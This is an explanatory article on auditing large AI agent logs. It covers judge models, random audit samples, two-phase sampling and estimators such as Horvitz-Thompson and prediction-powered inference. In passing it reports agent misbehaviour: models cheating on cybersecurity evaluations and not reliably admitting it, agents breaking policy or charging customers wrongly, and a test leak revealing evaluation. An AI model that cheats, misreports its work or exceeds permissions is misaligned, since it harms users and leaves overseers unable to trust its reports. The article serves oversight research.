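# Validation samples for large agent logs: estimating behaviour rates from a few graded transcripts

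## What agent logs contain and why only part of them can be graded or kept

An audit sample is a small set of records that an analyst draws at random from a much larger collection and gives to human reviewers to estimate how often something happens in the whole collection. Accountants and factory inspectors have long used such samples. Here the records come from AI agents, programs in which a language model works through a task by repeatedly calling a tool, such as a web browser or a command line, reading the output and choosing the next step. Each run produces a transcript, the full record of the instructions, the model's messages and reasoning, its tool calls, the tools' outputs and the final result. A log is the whole collection of transcripts that someone has a question about, such as how often the agents cheated or spent a customer's money without permission.

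A large log is too long for people to read in full, so analysts commonly use a judge, a second language model that reads each transcript and gives it a score or flag. A judge costs less than human review but makes mistakes. A human label, the verdict of a trained reviewer, is a better measurement, and analysts usually treat it as the truth even though reviewers make mistakes too. With an audit sample, the judge reads every transcript, people label a random subset, and the analyst uses their labels to correct the judge's results.

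### The parts of a transcript

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, divide an agent's record into inputs, an execution loop and outputs. The inputs are everything the agent has before it acts: the task and its constraints, any system prompt from the model's provider, and the configuration of the scaffold. The scaffold is the code around the model that supplies its tools, prompts and stopping rules. The inputs can be hard to reconstruct afterwards because the task's designer, the scaffold's author and the provider each supply some of them.

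Most of an agent log records a loop in which the model calls a tool and reads the output. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, described this loop in 6,390 transcripts of hacking exercises, in which nine models each attempted 71 tasks ten times. A system message gives the model its role, and a user message gives it the task. The model replies with an assistant message, which can contain hidden reasoning, a written commentary and a tool call. The tool's output comes next, then another assistant message, and so on until the agent submits the right answer, overflows its context window or uses up 2.5 million tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). Most of these transcripts ran to between 100 and 800 messages. At each step the scaffold fed the earlier messages back to the model but left out its earlier reasoning, so a complete transcript includes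 text that the model could no longer see.

*Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury, 2026) separates a single step into the agent's reasoning, the action it proposes, the action it takes and the observation that comes back. A grader needs that separation because an agent may say it will back up a database and then overwrite it instead, and only the tool call and its output show which it did.

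The outputs are the final submission and the grading record: the grader's input, rubric and decision. Kirgis and colleagues want evaluators to keep the grading record with the rest, because graders vary too, whether they are unit tests, text matches or language models. Dubois, Zorer and colleagues (2026), in *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems*, add metadata such as timestamps, token counts and error codes. Trimming tool outputs to save space can remove important evidence. In AgentHarm, a test that Dubois and colleagues cite, error messages exposed a file path containing the word "benchmark", which revealed to the model that it was being evaluated.

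### What a pass or fail mark leaves out

Most agent benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule, report only whether the agent passed. Kirgis and colleagues argue that this result alone doesn't justify the conclusions people draw from it: that a high score means a capable agent, that a capable agent will be useful outside the test, and that it will be safe there.

Their main evidence is τ-Bench Airline, a benchmark in which an agent serves a simulated customer, looks things up in a database and has to follow a policy document. They scored 13 models by the share of tasks each model solved on all five attempts. Language-model judges re-examined the grading, and the researchers then checked each question by hand. Of the 50 tasks, 25 had errors: policies that contradicted the official answer, ambiguous instructions, or faults in the database or the grading. Without those 25,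 the average score rose from 20.8% to 40.0%. This implies that the models almost never solved a flawed task on all five attempts, so results on about half of the benchmark mostly reflected its errors. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4 Turbo had similar scores, but the transcripts showed that simulated customers talked GPT-4 Turbo into breaking the airline's policy about four times as often.

A failed run can mislead in the same way. In AISI's hacking exercises, about 30% of one model's transcripts were roughly 800 messages long, and 95% of the model's messages in them were variants of an apology and a refusal. Although the model had never tried the exercises in these runs, they counted as failures of skill in the pass rate.

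Task scores can hide harm, the kind of failure that matters most for safety. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, point out that a web agent that declines to answer and one that leaks a user's credit card details both score zero. In their simulated airline bookings, one agent charged $2,010 to the wrong payment method for a customer with a budget of $1,000. (That agent's scaffold was defective because its prompt contained examples from the test, which Kapoor and colleagues discovered from the transcripts after spending about $1,000 on the runs.) Successful work can also contain faults. Ma, Hofmann and colleagues (2026), in *MAADBench*, ran agents through escape-room puzzles with known answers at every step and found that between 7.7% and 30.4% of failed actions, depending on the model, occurred in puzzles the agents went on to solve.

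Asking the agent what it did is no substitute either. According to AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, every model tested tried to cheat on some cybersecurity tasks, for instance by searching the internet for solutions or attacking systems outside the exercise. When AISI asked afterwards, the models did not reliably admit to cheating, and they described what they had done as wrong less than half the time.

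Kirgis and colleagues consider three objections to analysing transcripts. The first is that better benchmarks would make the transcripts unnecessary. They reply that no designer foresees every shortcut a capable agent will find. The second is that a success counts however the agent achieved it. They reply that a test is meant to predict behaviour elsewhere, and an agent that succeeded by a shortcut may fail if the setting changes slightly. The third, which is harder to answer, is that reading transcripts at scale requires judges, which make errors of their own, and that the money might be better spent on more runs. They reply that looking for one behaviour in a finished transcript is much easier than acting well over thousands of steps, and that each transcript is judged only a few times.

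That reply is convincing when the aim is to find incidents. If a coding agent has deleted a database, one case is enough, and a person can confirm it. The reply is less convincing when the aim is to estimate a rate, because every false alarm and every miss affects the estimate. Kirgis and colleagues concede that the burden of proof depends on the aim, and they ask for human labels on a held-out set. Cost then limits how many labels can be collected.

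### Human hours, judge calls and disk space

Kapoor and colleagues ran agents 21,730 times across nine models and nine benchmarks, which cost about $40,000 and produced a log of 2.5 billion tokens. Each run averaged about $1.84 and 115,000 tokens. The leaderboard had grown to 26,597 runs by April 2026, according to Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026), and *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) reports a cost of about $46,000 for 242 passes of an agent through a benchmark. Other evaluations cost more per run. Hugging Face estimates that one agent's pass through PaperBench, which involves replicating 20 machine-learning papers, costs about $9,500.

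Human grading is the largest of the three costs. Ma and colleagues point out that inspecting a long transcript to label every step is costly, and that new models produce new transcripts, which need new labels. In *An Empirical Study of Automating Agent Evaluation* (2026), three engineers with two hours of training took an average of 68 minutes per case to compare pairs of evaluation plans and code, with the agents' transcripts at hand. At an assumed wage of $20 an hour, that is about $23 a case. The labels for *OSReward* (2026), a benchmark for judges of agents that operate a computer screen, took roughly 800 hours. Even at $10 per transcript, labelling would cost more than five times what Kapoor and colleagues spent on average to produce each transcript, and labelling their whole log would have cost about $217,000.

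A judge read 2,184 transcripts, and people checked 116 of those it flagged, about half a percent of all the runs. They agreed with 87% to 100% of the flags they checked, depending on the benchmark. The researchers did not look for cases the judge had missed, which they considered much harder with such long transcripts.

Agent logs are also getting longer. AISI's *More compute, more capability* gives a rule of thumb for software and hacking tasks: work that takes a person a minute takes an agent thousands of tokens, an hour's work takes millions, and a week's work takes billions. Pilditch, Voudouris and colleagues (2026), in *Transect*, examined a single research run of 13 million tokens. The main agent made 554 tool calls, and 79 deployments of sub-agents generated 89% of the tokens. At 250 words a minute, a person would need around 650 hours to read the run. The researchers note that reviewer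 time cannot grow in step with the volume of transcripts.

Judge calls usually cost cents. *Lightweight, Rubric-Guided Trajectory Evaluation for Production AI Agents* (2026) reports that grading 73 transcripts cost $2.46 with a method that calls the judge several times per transcript, $0.42 with a single call to the same model, and $0.11 with a cheaper model, or between about 0.15 and 3.4 cents per transcript. Longer transcripts cost more. At the prices that Kapoor and colleagues list for September 2025, reading their average transcript once would cost about 1 cent with Gemini 2.0 Flash, 14 cents with GPT-5 and $1.73 with Claude Opus 4.1. Detailed rubrics can cost far more. Hugging Face puts the grading of one PaperBench paper at $66 or $830, depending on the judge. An analyst who revises a rubric and wants new verdicts for the whole log also has to pay for another pass.

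Plain text costs very little to store. Assuming four bytes per token, the leaderboard's 2.5 billion tokens fill 10 gigabytes. Large cloud providers charge about two cents per gigabyte per month, so storing them costs 20 cents a month. A log of 100,000 transcripts of the same average length fills 46 gigabytes, and keeping it for a year costs about as much as one human label.

Storage costs more when the log includes more than text. Agents that operate a screen leave a screenshot at every step, as in *OSReward*. With 50 steps per run and half a megabyte per screenshot, the same 100,000 transcripts take up 2.5 terabytes, at a still modest $50 a month. Saving a five-gigabyte snapshot of the agent's working environment for each run brings the log to 500 terabytes and $10,000 a month. For week-long runs of a billion tokens each, the text alone would cost $8,000 a month to store. Searchable storage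 also costs more than disk space. According to *The Evaluation Context Protocol (ECP)* (2026), teams routinely exhaust the one-gigabyte entry plans of commercial monitoring services within days of testing, and ordinary databases handle such deeply nested records badly.

Privacy can force operators to delete transcripts they could afford to store. An agent that works in somebody's mailbox, for example, copies private messages into its transcript. Dubois and colleagues advise filtering out personal data when building the database, and Kirgis and colleagues propose anonymised transcripts and gated access for outside evaluators. Princeton University's *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* publishes its transcripts in encrypted form, though it does so to keep test answers away from automated scrapers. None of this removes the risk of holding user data for years. Storage is therefore a constraint for operators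 with snapshots, very long runs, enormous traffic or users with sensitive data, while nearly everyone else is limited mainly by reviewers' time.

### An illustration in round numbers

In an invented example, an analyst has a log of 100,000 transcripts and wants to know how often agents broke an explicit rule. A judge call costs $0.05, so judging the whole log costs $5,000. A human label costs $10, which is at the low end of the figures above, so labelling everything would cost $1 million. The analyst can afford 1,000 labels. The table lists the facts of the example, including those the analyst cannot see.

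| Judge's verdict | Transcripts | Share that are real violations | Real violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 4,000 | 60% | 2,400 |
| Not flagged | 96,000 | 0.5% | 480 |
| Whole log | 100,000 | 2.88% | 2,880 |

The target rate is the share of transcripts in the log that a trained reviewer would give the label in question, here 2.88%. The judge flags 4%, because its 1,600 false alarms outnumber its 480 misses. Bias is the difference between the target rate and the rate a method gives on average. Running the same judge again, or on ten times as many similar transcripts, would not change the gap of 1.12 percentage points. An analyst also can't know in advance whether the judge's rate will be too high or too low. AISI calls its cheating rates lower bounds because the monitor may miss cases, but this is correct only if misses outnumber false alarms.

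If the analyst checked only the flagged transcripts, they would find that 60% of the flags are correct and lower the estimate from 4% to 2.4%. This is too low because it leaves out the 480 violations among the unflagged transcripts.

A random sample avoids both errors. In a simple random sample, every transcript has the same chance of being selected. To get to know a log, Dubois and colleagues instead recommend seeking out suspiciously quick successes, runs that hit a limit, or rare and critical topics. This is a good way to find problems, but the share of problems among those transcripts is not a valid estimate of the share in the log unless the analyst uses weights to correct for the unequal chances of selection. Looking back on its 6,390 transcripts, AISI wished for a sampling procedure that would put statistical bounds on how common a feature is across the full set.

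A plain random sample is unbiased, meaning that it is correct on average over all the samples that chance could have produced. Any single sample will miss by some amount. The standard error is the typical size of that miss, or more exactly the typical distance between an estimate and its average over repeated samples. For a rate *p* and a sample of *n* transcripts from a much larger log it is

√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*) = √(0.0288 × 0.9712 / 1,000) ≈ 0.0053,

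or 0.53 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval reaches about two standard errors to either side of the estimate. If the analyst drew many samples and computed an interval from each, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true rate.

Suppose the sample contains 29 violations, close to the expected number. The estimate is 2.9%, with an interval from about 1.9% to 3.9%. After spending $10,000, the analyst has an interval whose upper end is about twice its lower end and which only just excludes the judge's 4%. Halving the standard error would take four times as many labels, at a cost of $40,000. The estimate is this imprecise because reviewers spend most of their time on transcripts that contain few violations. The judge will have flagged about 40 of the 1,000 transcripts, and those contain about 24 of the violations. Reviewers read the other 960 to find about five more.

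## How two-phase sampling gives an unbiased estimate

A plain random sample does not use the judge's flags. In the illustration, the flagged 4% of the log contains five-sixths of the violations, so an analyst would want reviewers to read a much larger share of the flagged transcripts than of the unflagged ones. The resulting sample would contain far too many violations. But if the analyst chose both sampling rates and drew at random within each group, they can calculate the distortion and correct for it. Statisticians call this method two-phase sampling, or double sampling. It uses a measurement that takes little effort on many units, then one that takes more effort on a random subset of them.

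### A problem about household budgets

In 1937 the statistician W. Edwards Deming invited Jerzy Neyman to the graduate school of the US Department of Agriculture. Kuusela (2011), in *Paradigms in Statistical Inference for Finite Populations*, recounts that the economist Milton Friedman and Sidney Wilcox gave Neyman a problem there that he could not solve on the spot. To find out what families spent on food, for example, a specially trained enumerator had to interview each sampled family at length. The budget therefore allowed only a small sample, and families varied so much that a small sample would give a poor estimate. But a question about income cost little to ask, and income was correlated with spending.

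Neyman published a solution in 1938 in "Contribution to the Theory of Sampling Human Populations". Enumerators first ask a large random sample of families only the cheap question. The statistician sorts these families into strata by their answers and draws a small random sample from each stratum for the long interview. The large sample estimates each stratum's share of the population, and the small samples estimate the average spending in each. Multiplying each stratum's share by its average and adding the products gives an unbiased estimate of average spending in the whole population.

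Two-phase sampling is not always more precise than a simple random sample that costs the same. Neyman compared the two in an example with three strata. When the long interview cost four times as much as the short one, two-phase sampling had a 6% larger variance (the square of the standard error). When it cost 40 times as much, with the same strata, simple random sampling had a 46% larger variance. In the illustration, a human label costs 200 times as much as a judge call. The cheap measurement also has to be informative, because two-phase sampling gains nothing over a simple random sample if all the strata have the same average and spread.

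Kuusela credits the paper with the central idea behind the US Current Population Survey. Psychiatric epidemiologists later adopted the design for much the same reason that Friedman and Wilcox had wanted it. A screening questionnaire is quick, but a diagnosis requires a clinician or a long structured interview. In NatCen's *Adult Psychiatric Morbidity Survey*, which ran in England from March 2023 to July 2024, interviewers carried out 6,912 first-phase interviews that included screening questions, and clinically trained interviewers then assessed a subset of the participants. *Psychiatric disorders and urbanization in Germany* describes how the German health survey of 1998 followed up everyone who had screened positive for a mental disorder and a random half of those who had screened negative. The researchers then weighted the results to correct for the different sampling rates. They also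 had to adjust for people who refused to take part, a problem that doesn't arise with agent logs.

### From scores to weights

For an agent log, the judge takes the place of the questionnaire and the trained reviewer takes the place of the clinician. The judge first scores every transcript. The analyst then uses only these scores to set each transcript's inclusion probability, the chance that it will enter the audit sample. The analyst can use any number of probability levels. *Epidemiology of Alcohol Use in Late Adolescence in Greece* draws on a Greek survey of 5,614 secondary-school students in which the researchers used three levels. They selected everyone with a screening score in the top quarter, 30% of those in the middle and 10% of those in the bottom quarter.

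A random number generator then draws the sample, and reviewers label it. The analyst weights each label by one divided by the transcript's inclusion probability. Strief and Meeden note that this weight can be read as the number of units in the population that the sampled unit represents. A low-scoring Greek student, drawn with probability 10%, represents ten students, while a high-scoring one represents only themselves.

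The sum of the weighted labels is the Horvitz-Thompson estimator. Horvitz and Thompson derived it in 1952, and *Sample survey theory and methods* notes that Narain had proposed the same estimator a year earlier. The proof that it is unbiased takes only a few lines. Let *yᵢ* be 1 if a reviewer would call transcript *i* a violation and 0 otherwise, so that the true number of violations in a log of *N* transcripts is *T* = Σ*yᵢ*. Let *πᵢ* be the inclusion probability of transcript *i*, and let *Iᵢ* be 1 if the draw selects it and 0 if not. The weighted total is

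*T̂* = Σ *Iᵢ* *yᵢ* / *πᵢ*,

where the sum runs over the whole log, because transcripts outside the sample contribute zero. Only the *Iᵢ* depend on chance. The average of *Iᵢ* over all possible draws is 1 × *πᵢ* + 0 × (1 − *πᵢ*) = *πᵢ*, and therefore

E(*T̂*) = Σ *πᵢ* *yᵢ* / *πᵢ* = Σ *yᵢ* = *T*.

Dividing by *N* gives an unbiased estimate of the rate.

The proof makes no assumption about the judge. The scores enter only through the *πᵢ*, which cancel, so a bad judge makes the estimate less precise but does not bias it. The draws don't have to be independent either. But the analyst must know each *πᵢ*, and this fails if a reviewer swaps a dull transcript for a more interesting one or the analyst adds a few suspicious cases by hand, because the probability of selecting those transcripts is unknown. Reviewers can still use them as leads, but the estimate has to exclude the labels for these transcripts.

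Every inclusion probability must also be greater than zero. A transcript with *πᵢ* = 0 can never appear in the sum, so the estimator is unbiased only for the part of the log that could have been drawn. Zeros are easy to introduce by accident. A script may discard runs that crashed, the judge may return no score for transcripts longer than its context window, or the analyst may decide not to review transcripts that score below some cut-off. Making each such group a stratum with a small but positive sampling rate avoids the problem. Survey statisticians handle nonresponse in a similar way. *Sample survey theory and methods* describes a 1946 proposal by Hansen and Hurwitz to contact a sample by mail and then send interviewers to a random part of those who had not replied.

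Very small inclusion probabilities are permissible, but *Improved Horvitz-Thompson estimator in survey sampling* points out that they make the estimator's variance large, because a single sampled unit can have an enormous weight.

### Three ways to spend 1,000 labels

Suppose the analyst in the illustration spends all 1,000 labels on flagged transcripts. With 60% of the flags correct, the estimate is again 2.4%, and its standard error is

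0.04 × √(0.6 × 0.4 / 1,000) ≈ 0.0006,

or 0.06 percentage points, and the 95% interval runs from about 2.3% to 2.5%. This looks much better than the plain random sample, with its standard error of 0.53 points. But the true rate is 2.88%, nearly eight standard errors above the estimate. Labelling all 4,000 flagged transcripts would reduce the standard error to zero and leave the estimate 0.48 points too low.

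The labels on the flagged transcripts don't show how many violations the judge missed. They would be the same if it had missed none or if it had missed 9,600, which would put the true rate at 12%. The audit would report 2.4%, with the same narrow interval, however many it had missed. Kapoor and colleagues also checked only flagged transcripts, so their check could not have shown how often the behaviour occurred.

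An analyst who sees this danger might instead label 500 flagged and 500 unflagged transcripts. On average, the reviewers would find 300 violations among the flagged transcripts and 2.5 among the unflagged ones. The raw average of the 1,000 labels would then be about 30%, more than ten times the true rate, mostly because the analyst chose to make half of the sample flagged transcripts. With 900 flagged and 100 unflagged, it would be 54%. The raw average is right only when the sample has the same proportions as the log, here 40 flagged and 960 unflagged.

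The same 1,000 labels give the right answer once the analyst weights them:

| Judge's verdict | Transcripts | Labels | Inclusion probability | Weight | Violations found, on average | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 4,000 | 500 | 1/8 | 8 | 300 | 2,400 |
| Not flagged | 96,000 | 500 | 1/192 | 192 | 2.5 | 480 |
| Whole log | 100,000 | 1,000 | | | 302.5 | 2,880 |

The estimate is 2.88% on average. Its variance is the sum of what the two groups contribute, so the standard error is

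√(0.04² × 0.6 × 0.4 / 500 + 0.96² × 0.005 × 0.995 / 500) ≈ 0.0032,

or 0.32 points. A plain random sample would need about 2,800 labels to be as precise. The judge's $5,000 has to be counted too, which brings the cost of the two-phase audit to $15,000. Spending that sum on a plain random sample would buy 1,500 labels and a standard error of 0.43 points, so in Neyman's comparison the two-phase design wins.

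The two-phase estimate is much less precise than the flagged-only audit appeared to be, and the unflagged transcripts account for 92% of its variance. Each violation that reviewers find among them raises the estimate by 192 transcripts, or 0.19 percentage points. With 300 violations in the flagged half of the sample, finding two in the unflagged half gives an estimate of 2.78%, and finding three gives 2.98%. In about 8% of samples, reviewers find none in the unflagged half. The estimate then falls to around 2.4%, and the standard error calculated from the sample is misleadingly small because the unflagged transcripts seem to have no variation.

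For the same reason, a judge's misses increase the standard error more than its false alarms do. If the judge in the illustration raised none of its 1,600 false alarms but still missed 480 violations, the standard error with 500 labels in each group would hardly change, at 0.31 points. If it caught those 480 violations but still raised all its false alarms, the standard error would drop to 0.10 points. Deming, the statistician who had invited Neyman to Washington, reached the same conclusion about psychiatric surveys in a 1977 essay. According to the Deming Institute's summary, a screening test saves money only if it is cheap and produces few false negatives, while false positives are less important.

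### Verification bias

The flagged-only audit suffers from what medical statisticians call verification bias. This bias arises when doctors check a diagnosis mainly in patients who tested positive. For instance, men seldom have a biopsy if their blood level of the protein PSA is below a threshold such as 4 nanograms per millilitre, so a study based on biopsies contains little information about how many of these men have prostate cancer.

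Begg and Greenes analysed the problem in *Biometrics* in 1983. Researchers commonly calculated a test's sensitivity (the share of real cases it detects) and specificity (the share of healthy people it correctly clears) from verified patients alone. Begg and Greenes warned that leaving out unverified patients can seriously bias the results.

The illustration shows how large the bias can be. In the flagged-only audit, reviewers can confirm only violations that the judge flagged, so its sensitivity appears to be 100%. Its true sensitivity is 2,400 out of 2,880, or 83%. Adding unflagged transcripts without weighting them hardly helps. In the audit of 500 flagged and 500 unflagged transcripts, sensitivity calculated from the raw counts is 300 out of 302.5, or 99%, and specificity is 71% instead of the true 98%. The judge would therefore appear to miss almost no violations and raise frequent false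 alarms, when it actually misses one in six violations and flags only 2% of transcripts without one.

The share of flagged transcripts that are real violations, which doctors call the positive predictive value, stays at 60% in all three audits. *Verification problems in diagnostic accuracy studies* explains that predictive values are unbiased as long as the test result alone decides who gets verified, but become biased if other information about the patient plays a part. The same would happen in a log audit if an analyst picked out the flagged transcripts with alarming tool calls for review. The reviewers would then confirm more than 60% of the flags they checked, and the estimate would be too high even for the flagged group.

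Begg and Greenes' correction takes the share of real cases among verified positives and among verified negatives, and applies these shares to everyone who took the test. In the illustration, 60% of the 4,000 positives gives 2,400 violations and 0.5% of the 96,000 negatives gives 480, which recovers the sensitivity of 83%. This is the same calculation as weighting the labels by 8 and 192. The correction needs some verified negatives, so after a flagged-only audit the analyst would have to assume a miss rate, and the answer would depend on that assumption. The 2010 Australian psychosis survey avoided this problem. *Psychosis prevalence and physical, metabolic and cognitive co-morbidity* reports interviews with 1,825 people who had screened positive and 164 drawn at random from those who had screened negative.

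### When the judge reads only part of the log

The example so far assumes that the judge scores all 100,000 transcripts. With a large log and an expensive judge, this can be impractical, just as Neyman's survey could not ask every family in the country about its income. Claude Opus 4.1 would have cost Kapoor and colleagues $1.73 per transcript, and at that rate judging 100,000 transcripts would cost $173,000.

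The analyst can then draw a large random sample for the judge and a smaller one from it for the reviewers. Deming described two versions in *Some Stratified Sampling Plans in Replicated Designs* (1959). In both, the statistician draws a preliminary sample of fixed size, sorts only those units into strata, and keeps a random subset of each stratum. In one plan, the statistician keeps the same fraction of every stratum, and in the other, more units from the strata that vary most.

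Each label now needs a weight that reflects both draws. Suppose the judge reads 20,000 transcripts, so that each transcript in the log has a one-in-five chance of being read, and flags 800 of them. If reviewers label 500 of the 800, each flagged label gets a weight of 5 × 800/500 = 8. If they also label 500 of the 19,200 unflagged transcripts, each of those labels gets a weight of 5 × 19,200/500 = 192. These match the earlier weights only because 800 is exactly the expected number of flags, and in practice the count will vary from draw to draw. The estimate is still unbiased, which we can show by applying the earlier proof twice. For any given set of 20,000 transcripts, the weighted count of violations that reviewers find equals, on average, five times the number of violations in that set. Averaged over all the sets that the first draw could have produced, five times that number equals the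 total for the log.

The price is some extra variance, because the analyst no longer knows what share of the log the judge would flag and has to estimate it. To a close approximation, the addition is

*B* × (1/*n*₁ − 1/*N*),

where *n*₁ is the number of transcripts the judge reads and *B* is the variance between the groups, meaning the average squared distance of a group's violation rate from the overall rate, with each group counted by its size. (Neyman assumed a population so large that 1/*N* could be ignored.) In the illustration,

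*B* = 0.04 × (0.6 − 0.0288)² + 0.96 × (0.005 − 0.0288)² ≈ 0.0136.

Judging 20,000 transcripts instead of the whole log saves $4,000 and raises the standard error only slightly, from 0.315 to 0.324 points. Spending the $4,000 on 400 more labels, split evenly between the groups, lowers the standard error to about 0.28, so judging a fifth of this log is better value than judging all of it.

The extra term matters more when the judge is accurate. If the judge made no errors, *B* would equal the variance of the labels, and all the uncertainty would come from the first draw. With 20,000 transcripts judged, the standard error would then be 0.11 points, however many labels the reviewers added. With a weak judge, the limit is more likely to be the supply of flagged transcripts. A judge that flags 4% of transcripts has to process about 12,500 to give the reviewers 500 flagged ones.

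## Estimators that combine judge scores with human labels

Two-phase sampling uses the judge's flags before the draw, to decide how many transcripts of each kind reviewers will read. An analyst can also use the flags after the draw, when calculating the estimate. This helps even with a plain random sample, including one drawn before any judge had read the log. In the illustration, human labels on 1,000 randomly drawn transcripts gave a standard error of 0.53 percentage points. Adding the judge's flags can reduce this to 0.38.

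### The difference estimator

Once the judge has read the whole log, the analyst knows that it flags exactly 4% of transcripts, but not how far this is from the true rate. The audit sample can measure the gap, because every transcript in it has both a flag and a human label. The difference estimator adds the average gap to the judge's average:

*M* + (1/*n*) Σ (*yᵢ* − *mᵢ*).

Here *mᵢ* is the judge's score for transcript *i* (1 if flagged, 0 if not), *yᵢ* is the human label, *M* is the judge's average score over the whole log, and the sum runs over the *n* transcripts in the audit sample.

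Suppose the 1,000 audited transcripts happen to include 46 flagged ones. Reviewers confirm 28 of these and find five violations among the other 954. The judge therefore made 18 false alarms and five misses, so the average gap is (5 − 18)/1,000, or −1.3 percentage points. The estimate is 4.0% − 1.3% = 2.7%, while the labels alone would give 3.3%.

The estimator is unbiased because the expected average gap in a random sample equals the average gap in the whole log. That gap is the true rate minus *M*, so adding *M* gives the true rate. This holds for any judge whose scores do not depend on which transcripts the analyst drew.

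The judge's quality affects only the variance. *M* has no sampling error, so all the uncertainty comes from the average gap. Mozer (2026), in *PPI is the Difference Estimator*, gives the variance as

(1 − *n*/*N*) × *S*²/*n*,

where *S*² is the variance of the individual gaps across the log. (The factor in brackets is 0.99 in the illustration, and the calculations below ignore it.) The gap is −1 for the 1.6% of transcripts that are false alarms, +1 for the 0.48% that are misses, and zero for the rest. Its average is −0.0112 and its variance is 0.0208 − 0.0112² ≈ 0.0207, so the standard error is √(0.0207/1,000) ≈ 0.0045, or 0.45 points.

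If a judge scored every transcript too high by the same amount, all the gaps would be equal and a few labels would measure them exactly, so the error would not harm the estimate. Errors that vary between transcripts increase the standard error. A judge that scored each transcript 0 or 1 by coin toss would produce gaps with a variance of 0.278 and a standard error of 1.67 points, three times that of the labels alone, though the estimate would still average 2.88%.

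The plain difference estimator is poor value even with the fairly good judge in the illustration. Spending the $5,000 judge budget on human labels instead would give a standard error of 0.43 points.

### Tuning the weight on the judge

The difference estimator takes the judge's scores at face value, although 40% of the flags are wrong. The analyst can give the scores a weight λ instead:

*ȳ* + λ (*M* − *m̄*),

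where *ȳ* is the average label and *m̄* the judge's average score in the audit sample. In the example, the judge flagged 4.6% of the sample but only 4.0% of the log. Chance put too many flagged transcripts into the sample, and probably too many violations with them, so the analyst should lower the 3.3% somewhat. A weight of zero ignores the judge, and a weight of one gives the difference estimator. Any weight chosen without looking at the labels leaves the estimate unbiased, because *M* − *m̄* is zero on average.

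The weight that minimises the variance is Cov(*y*, *m*)/Var(*m*), the slope of the straight line that best predicts the label from the score. Survey statisticians therefore call the estimator with this weight the regression estimator. Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023) introduced it to machine learning in *PPI++* as a refinement of prediction-powered inference (PPI), which is what many AI researchers call the difference estimator. They calculate the weight from the data, so in large samples the estimate is never less precise than one based on the labels alone.

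In the illustration the covariance is 0.024 − 0.0288 × 0.04 ≈ 0.0228 and the variance of the flags is 0.04 × 0.96 = 0.0384, which gives a weight of about 0.6. With the best weight, the variance of the estimate is

Var(*y*) × (1 − ρ²)/*n*,

where ρ is the correlation between flags and labels. Here ρ is about 0.70 and the standard error is √(0.0280 × 0.514/1,000) ≈ 0.0038, or 0.38 points. The effective sample size, meaning the number of labels that would give the same precision without a judge, is *n*/(1 − ρ²), or about 1,950. For the plain difference estimator it is about 1,350.

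The table shows the standard errors, in percentage points, for the judge in the illustration and two worse ones. The second judge catches the same 2,400 violations but raises 7,600 false alarms instead of 1,600.

| Judge | Labels alone | Plain difference | Tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| As in the illustration | 0.53 | 0.45 | 0.38 |
| With 7,600 false alarms | 0.53 | 0.87 | 0.48 |
| Tosses a coin | 0.53 | 1.67 | 0.53 |

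All nine combinations are unbiased. The plain difference estimator is more precise than the labels alone only when the best weight is above one half, and the judge in the illustration barely meets that condition. Tuning the weight removes the risk that a bad judge will reduce precision, but the analyst still pays for the judge calls.

### Weighting by flag after the draw

With a yes/no judge, the tuned estimator is a familiar calculation in another form. A straight line fitted to two groups passes through both group averages, so its slope is the violation rate among flagged transcripts minus the rate among unflagged ones. Let *a* and *b* be these two rates in the audit sample, and *m̄* the share of the sample that the judge flagged. The average label is then *m̄a* + (1 − *m̄*)*b*, and the tuned estimate is

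*m̄a* + (1 − *m̄*)*b* + (*a* − *b*)(*M* − *m̄*) = *Ma* + (1 − *M*)*b*.

This estimator uses the share of flagged transcripts in the log instead of the share in the sample. In the example, *a* is 28/46, or 60.9%, and *b* is 5/954, or 0.52%, so the estimate is 0.04 × 60.9% + 0.96 × 0.52% ≈ 2.94%. Each flagged transcript in the sample represents 4,000/46 ≈ 87 transcripts in the log, and each unflagged one represents 96,000/954 ≈ 101.

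Survey statisticians call this post-stratification. It uses the same weighting as the two-phase audit, but the audit had 500 labels in each group, whereas here the split is left to chance. A random sample of 1,000 transcripts contains only about 40 flagged and 960 unflagged ones, so the standard error is 0.38 points instead of 0.32. The estimate is unbiased as long as the sample contains transcripts from both groups, even though the slope comes from the same labels.

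*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proves that, for a yes/no judge and a random audit sample, weighting by flag has the smallest large-sample variance of any well-behaved estimator that uses only flags and labels. It also proves that PPI++ with the best weight matches this variance.

There is more to gain when the judge gives a score from 0 to 10. If violations are rare at every score up to 8 and common at 9 and 10, a straight line fits badly and wastes information. Van der Laan and van der Laan (2026), in *"Calibeating" Prediction-Powered Inference*, note that a score can rank cases correctly and still be inefficient, because precision depends on how closely its value matches the expected label. They first use the human labels to convert the scores, either with a straight line, which gives nearly the same result as PPI++, or with isotonic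 regression, which fits a curve that can rise or stay level but never fall. In large samples, no other such curve gives a smaller variance. In simulations by Chen and colleagues, the judge gave ratings of 1, 2 or 3 that did not lie on a line with the true values. All the corrected estimators gave valid intervals, but averaging the labels separately for each rating gave narrower intervals than fitting a line.

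A flexible conversion can overfit the transcripts that reviewers labelled. Riaño (2026), in *Model-assisted estimation with a training subsample*, explains that the gaps in the sample are then smaller than those in the rest of the log, so the usual formula understates the variance. The standard remedy is cross-fitting, in which the analyst divides the labels into several parts and calculates the gaps in each part using a conversion fitted only on the others.

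### Unequal inclusion probabilities

The formulas above assume that every transcript had the same chance of selection. When the chances differ, the analyst divides each gap by the transcript's inclusion probability *πᵢ*, as the Horvitz-Thompson estimator does with labels:

(1/*N*) × [ Σ *mᵢ* + Σ (*yᵢ* − *mᵢ*)/*πᵢ* ].

The first sum runs over the whole log and the second over the audit sample. On average, the second sum equals the total of all the gaps in the log, so the result is again unbiased for any judge. The proof is the same as for the Horvitz-Thompson estimator.

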